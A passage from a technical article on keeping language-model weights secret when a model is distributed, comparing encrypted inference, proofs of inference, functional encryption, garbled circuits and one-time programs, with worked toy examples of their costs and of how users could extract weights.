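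Researchers have also moved on to larger models. *EncryptedLLM* (De Castro, Escudero and colleagues, 2025) still used GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million weights. Comparisons between papers are less reliable, because each team chooses its own hardware, input length and encryption settings. Shruthi Gorantala of Google, who co-leads a project to build common FHE benchmarks, said in an announcement by the Korean company DESILO (2026) that objective comparison had "remained out of reach" for this reason. The project has adopted THOR as its reference for encrypted language models.

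### Why encrypted weights would cost more

None of these systems gives users the weights. Fan and colleagues do not try to protect the weights. Cachemir is meant for proprietary models, but its weights are unencrypted on the server and stay secret only because they never leave it. TurboFHE and AEGIS also compute with unencrypted weights. Trask's film-review network had encrypted weights, but it was far too small to indicate the cost for a language model.

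When the weights are encrypted, nearly every multiplication involves two ciphertexts. Private inference encrypts the activations but not the weights, so only multiplications between activations involve two ciphertexts. For a 128-token prompt, Llama-3-8B performs about 4 billion of these, less than half a per cent of the total, and roughly 900 billion multiplications by weights.

To see what this adds, take an encrypted activation (c₀, c₁), which decrypts through c₀ + c₁·s, where s is the secret key. Multiplying it by an encoded but readable weight w gives (w·c₀, w·c₁), which takes two polynomial multiplications. If the weight is itself a ciphertext (w₀, w₁), the product is

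(c₀ + c₁·s)(w₀ + w₁·s) = c₀w₀ + (c₀w₁ + c₁w₀)·s + c₁w₁·s².

This takes four polynomial multiplications and leaves a term in s², which the user has to remove with an evaluation key. Removing it takes a lot of computation, but a matrix multiplication adds up many products, so the user can sum them first and remove the term once. The arithmetic for the weights therefore roughly doubles, with some extra work for each output. On its own, this would add little to a 20,000-fold overhead.

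Storage is the larger problem. In private inference, the server can keep the weights as ordinary 16-bit numbers and encode them shortly before use. THEMIS does this, which lets it run an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. TurboFHE also stores compact versions of the weights, and keeps encoded copies only where GPU memory is free. A user who has only encrypted weights cannot generate ciphertexts from a compact, readable file, and so has to store or receive the ciphertexts themselves.

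The size follows from the encryption settings. Gong and colleagues give an example with a 1,763-bit modulus, and ciphertexts of this kind commonly have 32,768 slots:

1. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of 1,763 bits. That makes 2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits, or about 29 MB.
2. With one weight in each of the 32,768 slots, each weight takes up about 880 bytes.
3. Eight billion weights then need about 7 TB, compared with 16 GB as ordinary 16-bit numbers.

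Encrypting the weights expands them 440-fold, according to a calculation that assumes the largest modulus. Nobody has measured this on a real file. Gong and colleagues report an expansion of about 110-fold for weights that a server has encoded but not encrypted, counting one coefficient per weight. The 440-fold figure is four times as large because encryption doubles the number of polynomials and giving each weight a whole slot uses two coefficients.

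The owner can shrink the file in three ways. The first is to use a smaller modulus. The modulus shrinks during a computation, and the owner only has to store each weight at the size it will have when the user needs it. Each weight takes half as many bytes as the modulus has bits, so a 200-bit modulus would need 100 bytes per weight, or 800 GB in total. The user then has to do every weight multiplication shortly before a bootstrap, when little of the activations' modulus is left. The second is to store two weights in each slot, since slots hold complex numbers with a real and an imaginary part, though the user then has to separate them. The third is to replace one of the two polynomials in each fresh ciphertext with a short seed. That polynomial is random, so an owner who holds the secret key can generate it from the seed and send only the seed. Together these measures would bring the file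 down to about 200 GB, roughly 12 times the size of the readable weights.

Storage and layout increase the size further. Software usually splits the large coefficients into pieces and stores each piece in a 64-bit word, even if the piece is shorter. Gong and colleagues therefore count about 40 MB for a full-size ciphertext instead of 29 MB. Many layouts also repeat weights so that they line up with the activations in the slots. The 700 GB of encoded weights for BERT-Base is more than 6,000 bytes per weight, and encrypting them in the same layout would double that.

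In the workstations that Honghui You and colleagues tested, the fastest link into a GPU carries 63 GB per second. Sending the 7 TB file through it once takes 112 seconds, longer than the 85.3 seconds that TurboFHE needs to process the whole prompt on one of these GPUs with readable weights. During decoding, the user would have to send the file again for every token, so a 500-token answer would take more than 15 hours in transfers alone, or about 26 minutes with the file reduced to 200 GB. Holding the entire 7 TB file in GPU memory would avoid these transfers but would require 88 H100s.

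### Faster matrix multiplication and special chips

Multiplying matrices in CKKS requires many rotations. In 2026 DESILO presented the Gentry–Lee scheme, which Craig Gentry, the inventor of the first FHE scheme, and Yongwoo Lee of DESILO designed around matrix multiplication. The scheme could help with encrypted weights in particular. If one ciphertext holds a whole matrix, the four products in the equation above can become matrix products of unencrypted numbers, which GPUs compute efficiently.

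In May, DESILO announced that Crypto 2026, a leading peer-reviewed cryptography conference, had accepted the main paper on the scheme and a second one on bootstrapping. DESILO also reported that it had added the scheme in April to its commercial software library for ordinary processors and Nvidia GPUs.

DESILO also claims that the scheme performs core matrix operations hundreds of times faster than the previous generation of FHE. The gain for a whole model would be smaller, because softmax, normalisation and bootstrapping would still take time. If matrix multiplication took up 80 per cent of the running time, making it a hundred times faster would make the whole run only about five times faster. DESILO's announcements of the scheme include no running time for a language model, and the use they describe is hiding prompts from an AI provider.

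Belfort is designing a chip for FHE. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the company expects the chip to cut time, cost and energy by a factor of 50 to 200 compared with Belfort's current prototype, and by up to 2,000 compared with ordinary processors. Neither comparison is with the GPUs that run Bel-0. Clubic reports that the company hopes to offer an encrypted cloud service by 2029 that is more efficient than running a model locally.

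If such a chip were 200 times faster than an H100, TurboFHE's overhead would fall from a factor of about 20,000 to 100, and one pass through the model would take about half a second. With encrypted weights, the chip would still have to read the whole file for each token. Even if the file were only 200 GB, reading it over a 63 GB-per-second link would take more than three seconds, so the chip would spend most of its time waiting for data unless it had enough memory for the entire model.

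## Proving that the agreed computation was run

With FHE, the owner controls what a user can read by choosing which results to decrypt. But a ciphertext does not show which computation produced it. In the toy scheme, a user can skip the model altogether and submit the encrypted weight 50,070 as if it were an answer. The owner then computes

(50,070 mod 10,007) mod 16 = 35 mod 16 = 3

and hands over the weight. Checking each request against a list of the published ciphertexts would not help, because the user can first add an encryption of 0, such as 30,037. The sum, 80,107, is on no list and still decrypts to 3.

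In CKKS, one ciphertext can hold 32,768 weights, so an 8-billion-parameter model fills about 244,000 ciphertexts. If the owner decrypts the scores for 130,000 possible tokens after every pass, they decrypt four ciphertexts per pass, or 2,000 for a 500-token answer. A user who submits encrypted weights in place of the scores could therefore extract the entire model in about 120 answers. Extraction is much slower if the owner releases only the chosen token. The user can still encode weights in the 17 bits of each token number, but at 8 bits per weight they would need about 7.5 million answers to extract them all.

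Sperling and Kulkarni, in *SONNI* (2025), describe the same weakness in a setting with three parties. A client has private data, a provider has a model, and a hired server does the computing. The client and the provider encrypt their contributions under separate keys, and both must help decrypt the result. A dishonest server working with the client can return the encrypted model parameters in place of the result. The provider helps decrypt them without noticing, because the client's key still hides the contents. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. A user who runs an encrypted model is both client and server, and so can carry out the attack alone. The owner might notice strange answers unless the user masks them.

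Sperling and Kulkarni propose hiding tests in the ciphertext. The provider puts random values in some of the slots, along with a secret function for the server to apply to them, and shuffles the slots so that the server cannot tell tests from real data. The client must show that the test results are right before the provider helps to decrypt the rest. This prevents bulk theft but not small leaks. With 32 test slots out of 1,024, they estimate a 72 per cent chance of stealing 10 parameters unnoticed and about a 1 per cent chance of stealing 128.

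This would be hard to apply to a distributed language model. The provider has to rearrange the encrypted parameters to match each shuffle, and an owner who has published a file of hundreds of gigabytes cannot do that for every prompt. If the arrangement stayed fixed, a user could find the test slots by trial and error.

### Tags that follow the computation

A homomorphic authenticator is a tag that the owner attaches to a number and that the user can compute on alongside the number. The tag on the result then shows whether the agreed computation produced it. In a simple version that Catalano and Fiore published in 2013, the tags are polynomials. A miniature example, again with the weight 3 and the input 4, works as follows:

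1. The owner picks a secret position, 10, and a secret value for the weight, 43. The tag is the straight line that has the value 3 at position 0 and 43 at position 10, which is 3 + 4z.
2. The user multiplies the tag by 4 and gets 12 + 16z. Its value at position 0 is the answer, 12.
3. The owner does the same calculation with the secret value, 43 × 4 = 172, and checks that the user's line has this value at position 10. It does, since 12 + 160 = 172.

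If the user submits the weight's own tag instead, the check fails because 3 + 4z is only 43 at position 10. To pass 3 off as the answer, the user needs a line that goes from 3 at position 0 to 172 at the secret position, and they don't know where that is. (Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo a large prime.)

Each tag reveals the number it protects, so an owner with secret weights would have to tag the numbers that make up the ciphertexts. The tags also grow when the user multiplies tagged numbers. Worse, in this basic version the owner has to repeat the whole computation on the secret values, which would be as much work as the user does for an encrypted language model.

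Verifiable FHE is a general name for FHE with an authenticator or proof to check that a ciphertext came from the agreed computation. Terms in this area are not standardised. "Authenticated evaluation", for example, can cover both methods that give a result only for an authorised input and methods that accept a result only if the agreed computation produced it. Similar phrases mean other things. In South, Camuto and colleagues' *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), an evaluation is a benchmark test, and the proof shows that a model with secret weights achieved the stated score. In Ganji's talk *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (2025), "secure function evaluation" means two parties computing something together without showing each other their data.

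### How a proof of inference works

Succinct zero-knowledge proofs spare the verifier from repeating the computation. "Succinct" means that the proof is short and quick to check compared with the work it covers. "Zero-knowledge" means that it reveals nothing except that the statement is true. For a language model, the statement is that output y came from running the committed weights on input x. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the building blocks, which fit together like this:

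1. Commit. The prover publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of all the weights. The prover cannot change the weights afterwards without the fingerprint giving it away, but can "open" the commitment to prove particular facts about them.
2. Write the pass as equations. These use whole numbers modulo a prime. Multiplying a weight w by an input x to get y becomes w·x − y = 0. Exponentials and square roots do not reduce to short equations, so the designer puts their valid input–output pairs in a table, and the prover shows that every pair used is in the table.
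3. Prove. The prover runs the model, records every intermediate number, and produces a proof that these numbers satisfy all the equations.
4. Verify. The verifier checks the proof against the fingerprint, x and y.

Most of the equations come from matrix multiplications, which are long sums of products. A method called sumcheck lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Take the weights (1, 2, 3, 4), the inputs (5, 6, 7, 8) and the claim that their products add up to 70. The prover blends the first half of each list with the second half, using a variable X. The weights become (1 + 2X, 2 + 2X) and the inputs (5 + 2X, 6 + 2X), so X = 0 gives the first halves and X = 1 the second halves. The sum of the products is now

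g(X) = 17 + 28X + 8X².

The prover sends g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 17 + 53 = 70. The verifier then picks a random value for X, say 3. The prover must show that the blended lists (7, 8) and (11, 12) give g(3) = 173, which is the same kind of claim about lists half as long. Another round, with the random number 5, leaves only the claim that 12 × 16 = 192. The verifier can calculate the 16 from the inputs, and the prover opens the commitment to show that the committed weights, blended with 3 and 5, give the 12.

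A prover that claims 71 has to send some other polynomial in place of g. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so a random X almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws each X from a set of about 2¹²⁴ numbers. A sum of a billion products takes only 30 rounds. In practice the prover derives each X by hashing the earlier messages, so it can send the whole proof at once.

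### What a valid proof establishes

Soundness means that a dishonest prover cannot get a false statement accepted. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) defines soundness for inference to mean that, if y is not the output of the committed model on x, no efficient prover can make the verifier accept y with more than negligible probability. Solberg calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, a figure that relies partly on a computational puzzle that increases the computation needed for each attempt at cheating.

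This guarantee covers only the weights that match the fingerprint. A provider that commits to a cheap model and advertises it as an expensive one can still produce valid proofs. The verifier therefore has to get the fingerprint from a source other than the provider, and Sable assumes that a public registry supplies it.

The guarantee also covers only the exact function in the equations. Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and software, so Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. For Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions agree on the most likely next token at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text collection. Anthropic's FlashProve, another recent prover, also uses a whole-number version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from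 the ordinary model matched that version's top choice at every position. A provider that wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the whole-number model.

For a hosted model, the owner proves to the user that an answer came from the advertised model. The proof has to hide the weights, but each of Sable's proofs reveals a small random part of the encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all. Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

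When the weights are encrypted, the user must prove to the owner that the submitted ciphertext came from running the agreed program on the published encrypted weights and the authorised prompt. The statement being proved must include the prompt's fingerprint from the permission token, or a user could get permission for one prompt and run another. If the user masks the answer, the proof must also show that the mask is a number the user knows. Otherwise, the user could compute a "mask" from the encrypted weights that cancels the answer and leaves a weight in its place. The proof does not have to hide the weights, because the user has never seen them unencrypted, but it can hide the prompt.

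Proofs alone do not restrict use, because a user can run the encrypted model as often as they like without proving anything. But the owner can refuse to decrypt results that lack a valid proof, and when the model is hosted, a proof lets the user check which model was run. CKKS results can leak the key even when they are proven correct, so the owner still has to add noise to them.

South and colleagues suggest that a hosted provider could avoid delays by answering immediately and delivering the proof later, or only when challenged. This is good enough for catching a provider that has switched models, but an owner who decrypts before checking the proof may already have given away weights.

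### Proof times and sizes

Until recently, provers could handle only small language models or took a very long time. The main earlier system for larger models, zkLLM (2024), took 388.3 seconds to prove an inference of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Qu, Sun and colleagues' *zkGPT* (2025) proves one run of GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds on an ordinary server processor, according to Xia and colleagues. The company Polyhedra (2025) claimed about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core.

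Two much larger demonstrations appeared in November 2026. Sable proves inference for Qwen2.5-32B on a single GPU, Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. FlashProve proves inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion per token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100. It does this by proving 24 requests together. A single request takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a more efficient way to check inference whose title does not refer to the Llama model.

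| System | Model | Tokens processed | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | One inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 | 59 s alone, about 9 s each in a batch | 18.8 MB | 17–21 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s |

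These rows differ in what they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the 1,024-token text. A Sable proof checks every token of the reply and where the model stopped, but it does not hide the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve also cannot handle longer texts or random sampling, and that someone who times a proof might learn something about the weights.

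FlashProve spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights before its first proof, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Infobae also reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code.

Proving now takes far less computation than running a model under FHE, but still much more than ordinary processing. FlashProve takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing of the same text, compared with about 20,000 times for the fastest encrypted run of an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as Solberg's own software takes to run the whole-number model, and about 90 times as long as a faster standard program. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

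Weaker checks need less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a protocol in which the prover commits to all the intermediate values but reveals only a few of them. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.4. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the computation for only a sample of the model's layers, and its largest experiment was a single run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Sampling gives less assurance to an owner who decrypts, because a thief has to falsify only one step. Checking one randomly chosen layer out of 32 would miss 31 in 32 such attempts, although it would probably catch someone who made the 120 attempts needed to steal a whole model. Remote attestation, a signed statement from trusted hardware about the program it runs, also needs little computation, but the verifier has to trust the hardware's maker.

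### Proofs about encrypted computations

All the systems in the table prove computations on readable weights. The owner of an encrypted model needs proof of a computation on ciphertexts, which none of them provides. Xia and colleagues' table of representative systems lists no such system either, and Wang treats FHE as a separate technique that one could combine with proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) does combine privacy with verification, by starting from inference on hidden data and adding a few extra tokens to check the work. But its method is meant to let a user check a hosting company, whereas an owner who decrypts for a user has to check the user's computation.

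The same proof methods apply in principle, because FHE is also arithmetic on whole numbers, but FHE involves far more of it. Sable's equations use numbers of at most 31 bits, and most values in the model fit into one such number. A full-size CKKS ciphertext has 131,072 coefficients of 1,763 bits, each of which would have to be split into nearly 60 pieces. A ciphertext encrypting 32,768 values would therefore need almost 8 million pieces, or more than 200 per value. The intermediate steps of rotations, rescaling and bootstrapping would add more.

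Proving would also increase the running time. Sable takes 50 times as long to prove an unencrypted computation as to run it. If the same ratio held for encrypted computation, TurboFHE's time for a 128-token prompt would grow from 94.5 seconds to about 80 minutes. This estimate is optimistic, because much of the speed of the provers in the table comes from the small numbers and simple matrix products of an unencrypted model.

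Checking a proof also has to cost the owner less than running the model. Sable's 19 seconds of checking on one processor core would cost about 0.03 cents at an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour. Running the whole-number model on the same 4,096 tokens takes 1.86 seconds of GPU time, or about 0.13 cents at the $2.50 an hour that Solberg uses. Running the model therefore costs only about five times as much as checking the proof. If proofs about ciphertexts took more than five times as long to check, an owner who is allowed to see the prompt would save money by running the model and sending back the answer.

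## Functional encryption, garbled circuits and one-time programs

With FHE, the owner has to decrypt every answer, and needs proof of what each ciphertext contains before doing so. With functional encryption and garbled circuits, the user's own machine produces a readable answer, so the owner doesn't have to decrypt it. The owner gives permission beforehand by issuing something the user needs to run the model on a particular prompt.

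### Keys that reveal one function

With ordinary encryption, a key holder can read the whole message and everyone else learns only its length. Functional encryption also allows keys that reveal one chosen function of the message and nothing more. Boneh, Sahai and Waters (2011), in *Functional Encryption*, define a scheme for a function F(k, x) as four procedures:

- Setup produces public parameters and a master key, which the owner keeps.
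- Key generation uses the master key to turn a value k into a secret key for k.
- Encryption uses the public parameters to turn a message x into a ciphertext.
- Decryption combines the secret key for k with the ciphertext and returns F(k, x).

The repaired version of *OML*'s theorem uses such a scheme, with the weights as the message and the prompt as k. Boneh and colleagues mention the same arrangement, an encrypted program with a key for one specific input.

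Cheng and colleagues propose the reverse in their appendix. The owner publishes a function key for the model, and the encrypted prompt serves as the permission, as in the FHE design from the same appendix. Here, though, the user applies the function key to the encrypted prompt and reads the answer directly.

The definition of functional encryption does not guarantee that the model stays hidden, although Cheng and colleagues state that this approach protects the entire model, including its architecture. Under that definition, the scheme hides the message from whoever holds a function key, and the message here is the prompt, which the user already knows. The model is inside the function key, which may be fully readable. To hide the model, the owner would need a stronger, function-hiding scheme or would have to disguise the weights before making the key.

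Security is also difficult to define. The guarantee behind the repaired theorem covers only pairs of messages that give the same result under every key the attacker holds, and Boneh and colleagues show that this is too weak for some functions. Suppose everyone may learn an irreversibly scrambled version of a message x, and no two messages have the same scrambled version. Then no such pair exists, so even a scheme that publishes x itself meets the definition. A stricter definition requires that a simulator could reproduce everything the attacker sees from the permitted results alone. Boneh and colleagues prove that no scheme can meet their version of it unless the proof treats a hash function as an idealised random object.

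### Inner products and quadratics

Functional encryption for all functions is essentially equivalent to iO (Ryffel, Dufour-Sans et al., 2019, *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption*). Practical schemes exist for two narrow classes: inner products, which are sums of products such as 3 × 4 + 5 × 2, and quadratic functions, which can also multiply two encrypted numbers.

A stripped-down inner-product scheme needs only addition and multiplication. Suppose the weights are 3 and 5:

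1. The owner picks the secret numbers 40 and 70, adds them to the weights and publishes 43 and 75.
2. For the input (4, 2), the owner issues the token 4 × 40 + 2 × 70 = 300.
3. The user computes 4 × 43 + 2 × 75 = 322 and subtracts 300. This leaves 22, which is 3 × 4 + 5 × 2.

The user can double this token to get 600, which works for the input (8, 4). With a second token for an unrelated input, the user has two equations for the two weights and can solve them. A better scheme would not prevent this, because the authorised answers themselves determine the weights.

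Ryffel and colleagues designed a faster scheme for quadratic functions. It hides numbers as exponents in special algebraic groups, where anyone can multiply two hidden numbers once. The result is also an exponent, and the user can recover it quickly only if it is small. Evaluating the function also decrypts the result, so the result cannot serve as the encrypted input to another function. *SoK* (2022), a survey of machine learning with functional encryption, lists three projects that use quadratic schemes, all of which run two-layer networks.

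A language model performs hundreds of multiplications in succession, so an owner with a quadratic scheme would have to let the user see the activations between layers, which would reveal the weights. If a layer multiplies lists of 4,096 numbers by a weight matrix, the user can solve for the whole matrix (apart from rounding errors) from 4,096 independent lists and their results. Each token of a prompt supplies one list, so a few long prompts could be enough.

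### What a partly encrypted classifier leaked

Ryffel and colleagues tested their scheme on 60,000 images of handwritten-style digits in two fonts. The encrypted part of the network reduced each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers, squared them, and combined the squares into ten readable outputs. Ordinary layers then used these outputs to identify the digit. The network was right more than 97.7 per cent of the time. On an Intel Core i7 processor, encrypting an image took 12.1 seconds and evaluating the function took 2.97 seconds.

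The ten visible outputs revealed more than the digit. Ryffel and colleagues trained a second network to guess the font from them, which it did correctly 93.5 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for random guessing. When every image showed the same digit, it reached 96.9 per cent. Reducing the outputs from ten to four lowered the accuracy to 76.4 per cent. Training the encrypted part to defeat a simulated attacker helped more. Ten other standard attack methods then identified the font correctly 52.5 to 58.9 per cent of the time on images of the same digit. But this defence covers only features the designer anticipated.

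The experiment protected the images but left the weights exposed, because the function key in this scheme contains the function in readable form. Ryffel and colleagues suggest future work on hiding the function for sensitive networks.

### Garbling one gate

Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s, can hide the weights and still produce a readable answer. The owner writes the computation as a circuit of logic gates and picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. The user works through the circuit with one label per wire, without knowing which bit each label represents.

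Take an AND gate with one bit of a weight on its first input wire and one bit of the prompt on its second. In this miniature version, the labels are three-digit numbers:

- Weight wire: 417 means 0 and 862 means 1.
- Prompt wire: 238 means 0 and 593 means 1.
- Output wire: 705 means 0 and 148 means 1.

For each combination of inputs, the owner multiplies the two input labels, keeps the last three digits, and adds them to the correct output label.

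| Weight bit | Prompt bit | Last three digits of the product | Output label | Published number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 417 × 238 → 246 | 705 | 951 |
| 0 | 1 | 417 × 593 → 281 | 705 | 986 |
| 1 | 0 | 862 × 238 → 156 | 705 | 861 |
| 1 | 1 | 862 × 593 → 166 | 148 | 314 |

The owner publishes only the last column, sorted by whether the two input labels are odd or even. Suppose the weight bit is 1, so the file contains the label 862, and the user has received the label 593 for a prompt bit of 1. Since 862 is even and 593 is odd, the user picks 314. They subtract 166 and get 148, the label for an output of 1. They cannot decode the other numbers without the missing labels. (In the miniature version, they could try all thousand possibilities. Real labels have 128 bits, and a proper cipher replaces the multiplication.)

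### Garbling a whole pass

To garble a whole pass through a model, the owner repeats this for every gate, and the output label of one gate becomes an input label of the next. The file contains all the gate tables, one label for each bit of the weights, and a list matching the labels on the final wires to bits, so the user can read the answer without the owner's help.

The permission for a prompt is one label for each of its bits. A 1,000-token prompt has about 17,000 bits, so its labels take up 272 kB. An attacker has no check to delete, because the tables are useless without the labels. The owner sees the prompt when picking the labels, unless the two parties use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the user receives one of two labels for each bit without the owner learning which. The owner can then count prompts but cannot screen them.

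A garbled circuit is safe for only one input. Suppose the owner issues labels for a second prompt, in which the bit in the example is 0. The user now also has the label 238. They pick 861, subtract 156 and get 705, whereas the first prompt gave 148. If the weight bit were 0, both prompts would have given 705, so it must be 1. A user who has both labels on enough wires can read the weights this way.

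The user can also mix labels from the two prompts. If the prompts differ in 100 bits, the user can choose either label for each of those bits and so run the model on 2¹⁰⁰ different inputs, although the owner permitted only two. The owner therefore has to garble the model again for each prompt.

### The size of a garbled language model

A rough calculation for an 8-billion-parameter model with 8-bit weights and activations shows how large each garbled file would be. It assumes the half-gates method, which Zahur, Rosulek and Evans published in 2015. This method stores two 128-bit numbers, or 32 bytes, for an AND gate and nothing for an XOR gate, so only the AND gates count:

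1. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by the school method takes 64 AND gates for the products of single bits and 56 to add them up, or 120 in total.
2. Each result has 16 bits. A sum of 4,096 such results needs up to 28 bits, so adding one to the running total takes about 28 more AND gates.
3. Eight billion weights × 148 gates is about 1.2 trillion AND gates.
4. At 32 bytes each, they take up about 38 TB.

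This size is for one token and excludes softmax, normalisation and attention. Downloading that much data over a 1 gigabit per second connection would take three and a half days. Every token of the prompt must also pass through the weights, so a 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would need about 57,000 TB. The FHE-encrypted weights take up about 7 TB before any compression, which is less than the garbled file for a single token, and the user can reuse them.

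Garbling would take the owner more computation than answering the prompt. Preparing the tables for one token takes several trillion cipher operations, while running the model for that token takes about 16 billion multiplications and additions. However, the owner can prepare the tables before the user chooses a prompt. Experiments have used far smaller networks. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025), for example, covers a two-layer network with three inputs.

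### Reusable garbled circuits

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2012), in *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption*, constructed the first garbled circuits that stay secure on many inputs. They built them from a form of functional encryption that needs only the LWE assumption. For a distributed model, the construction works like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights under an ordinary secret key r. They publish one function key, for the function "decrypt these weights with r and run the model on x".
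2. The token for a prompt x is a functional encryption of the pair (r, x).
3. The user applies the function key to the token and reads the answer.

The user can read the function key without learning the weights, because they are encrypted inside it. The user cannot make a token for a new prompt without knowing r.

The scheme combines several tools that owners could also use separately. The token contains an FHE encryption of (r, x) and a small garbled circuit that only performs FHE decryption. The user runs the published function under FHE, which gives an encrypted answer, and then needs labels to feed that answer into the garbled circuit. Attribute-based encryption releases only the labels that match the result of the published function, so the user cannot get the labels to decrypt anything else, such as the encrypted r. The owner therefore needs neither a decryption service nor a proof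 that the user ran the right computation. Each garbled circuit is safe for only one use, but each token contains a new one.

Goldwasser and colleagues call this token-based obfuscation. It produces a model that gives readable answers only to authorised prompts, which was the aim of *OML*'s iO-based theorem, but it relies on a much better-studied assumption. However, the owner has to encrypt each prompt and therefore sees it.

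A token's size grows with the depth of the circuit (the longest chain of gates from input to output) and the length of the answer, but not with the total number of gates. For a large enough model, the owner could therefore issue a token with less work than answering the prompt. The scheme is secure only if the owner issues one function key, or a number fixed in advance. This is enough for a single model, but an owner who keeps releasing new versions needs a new set of keys for each.

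The user has to do far more work than with FHE alone, because the attribute-based layer has to follow every step of the homomorphic computation. If it slowed that computation by another factor of 20,000, about as much as FHE slows an ordinary run, TurboFHE's 94.5 seconds for a 128-token prompt would become 22 days. This illustrative figure leaves out the work of decrypting the weights under FHE.

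File size is less of an obstacle in theory. *How to Compress (Reusable) Garbled Circuits* (Gentry, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2013) reduced the reusable garbled circuit to the size of the original circuit plus an amount that depends only on the original circuit's depth and the security level. Earlier constructions, including single-use ones, multiplied the circuit's size.

### One-time programs

An owner might want to sell a fixed number of uses and then have no further contact with the user. *One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) defines a one-time program for a function f as one that the user can run on a single input x of their choice, and that reveals nothing about f beyond the pair (x, f(x)). As in virtual black-box obfuscation, a simulator must be able to reproduce whatever an attacker gets from the program, but here the simulator may query f only once. A k-time program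 allows k inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that vendors could use them as preview versions of their software.

Software alone cannot achieve this. Suppose a program contains a counter and stops after one use. The user can copy the file before running it, and restoring the copy resets the counter, so the program can run again on a different input. Moving the counter elsewhere on the machine does not help, because the user can save and restore the entire disk and memory, as virtual machines routinely do. A time limit does not help either, because the user controls the clock. The user still gets two answers, which a simulator with one query cannot reproduce unless the second can be worked out from the first.

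Obfuscation cannot prevent the attack, because it works however well the file hides its contents. The attack also does not require breaking any cryptography.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a simple hardware device, the one-time memory. It stores two keys, k₀ and k₁. The user enters a bit b and receives the key for that bit, and the device then refuses further requests. It performs no cryptographic computation. It is secure if memory it never reads does not leak and nobody can reset the single bit that records whether it has been used.

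A garbled circuit and a set of these devices make a one-time program. The owner puts the two labels for each input bit into a separate device, and the user reads out the labels for their chosen input. A 1,000-token prompt would need about 17,000 devices. The owner does not see the prompt and can go offline after delivering the hardware, but cannot refuse a particular prompt.

The user could study the garbled circuit and read some labels before choosing the remaining input bits. The usual security proof for garbled circuits does not cover this, because its simulator needs the program's output before it can produce a fake circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues solve the problem by hiding an extra random bit in every device, which the user receives whichever label they choose. These bits mask the program's output, so the user cannot read it until they have used all the devices, and by then they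 have fixed the whole input.

The one-time program is still about as large as the garbled computation, or 38 TB per token for a language model. A secure processor with a built-in counter would keep the program small, but the processor would have to run the entire model. With reusable garbled circuits, the owner could distribute the model once and use one-time programs only to encrypt the user's inputs, so each one-time program would contain an encryption procedure instead of a pass through the model. The user would still need new devices for every prompt.

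Even the simple memory device is hard to obtain. A blog post also called *One-Time Programs* (2022) says the hardware the theory requires does not exist. It introduces an attempt to build one-time programs with hardware already in phones and cloud services.

### Metering without the owner

To limit the number of uses, an owner needs a record of uses that the user cannot reset. A server outside the user's control can keep this record, as when users must request a token for every prompt. Otherwise, the record has to be in tamper-resistant hardware on the user's side.

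Selling tokens in advance does not avoid this requirement. The owner can issue a token for each prompt the user has already chosen, and copying one only lets the user obtain the same answer again. But a token sold before the user has chosen a prompt has to work for any prompt, and with software alone, the user could copy it and use the model without limit.

Quantum mechanics offers a possible exception, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. In 2009 Scott Aaronson proposed quantum copy protection, which stores a program in such a state so that the user can run but not duplicate it. Copy protection is impossible for any function that the user can learn from its outputs, because the user can then write an ordinary program for it and copy that. To run a protected language model, the user would also need a quantum computer large enough for the whole model.

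## Trusted hardware in place of cryptography

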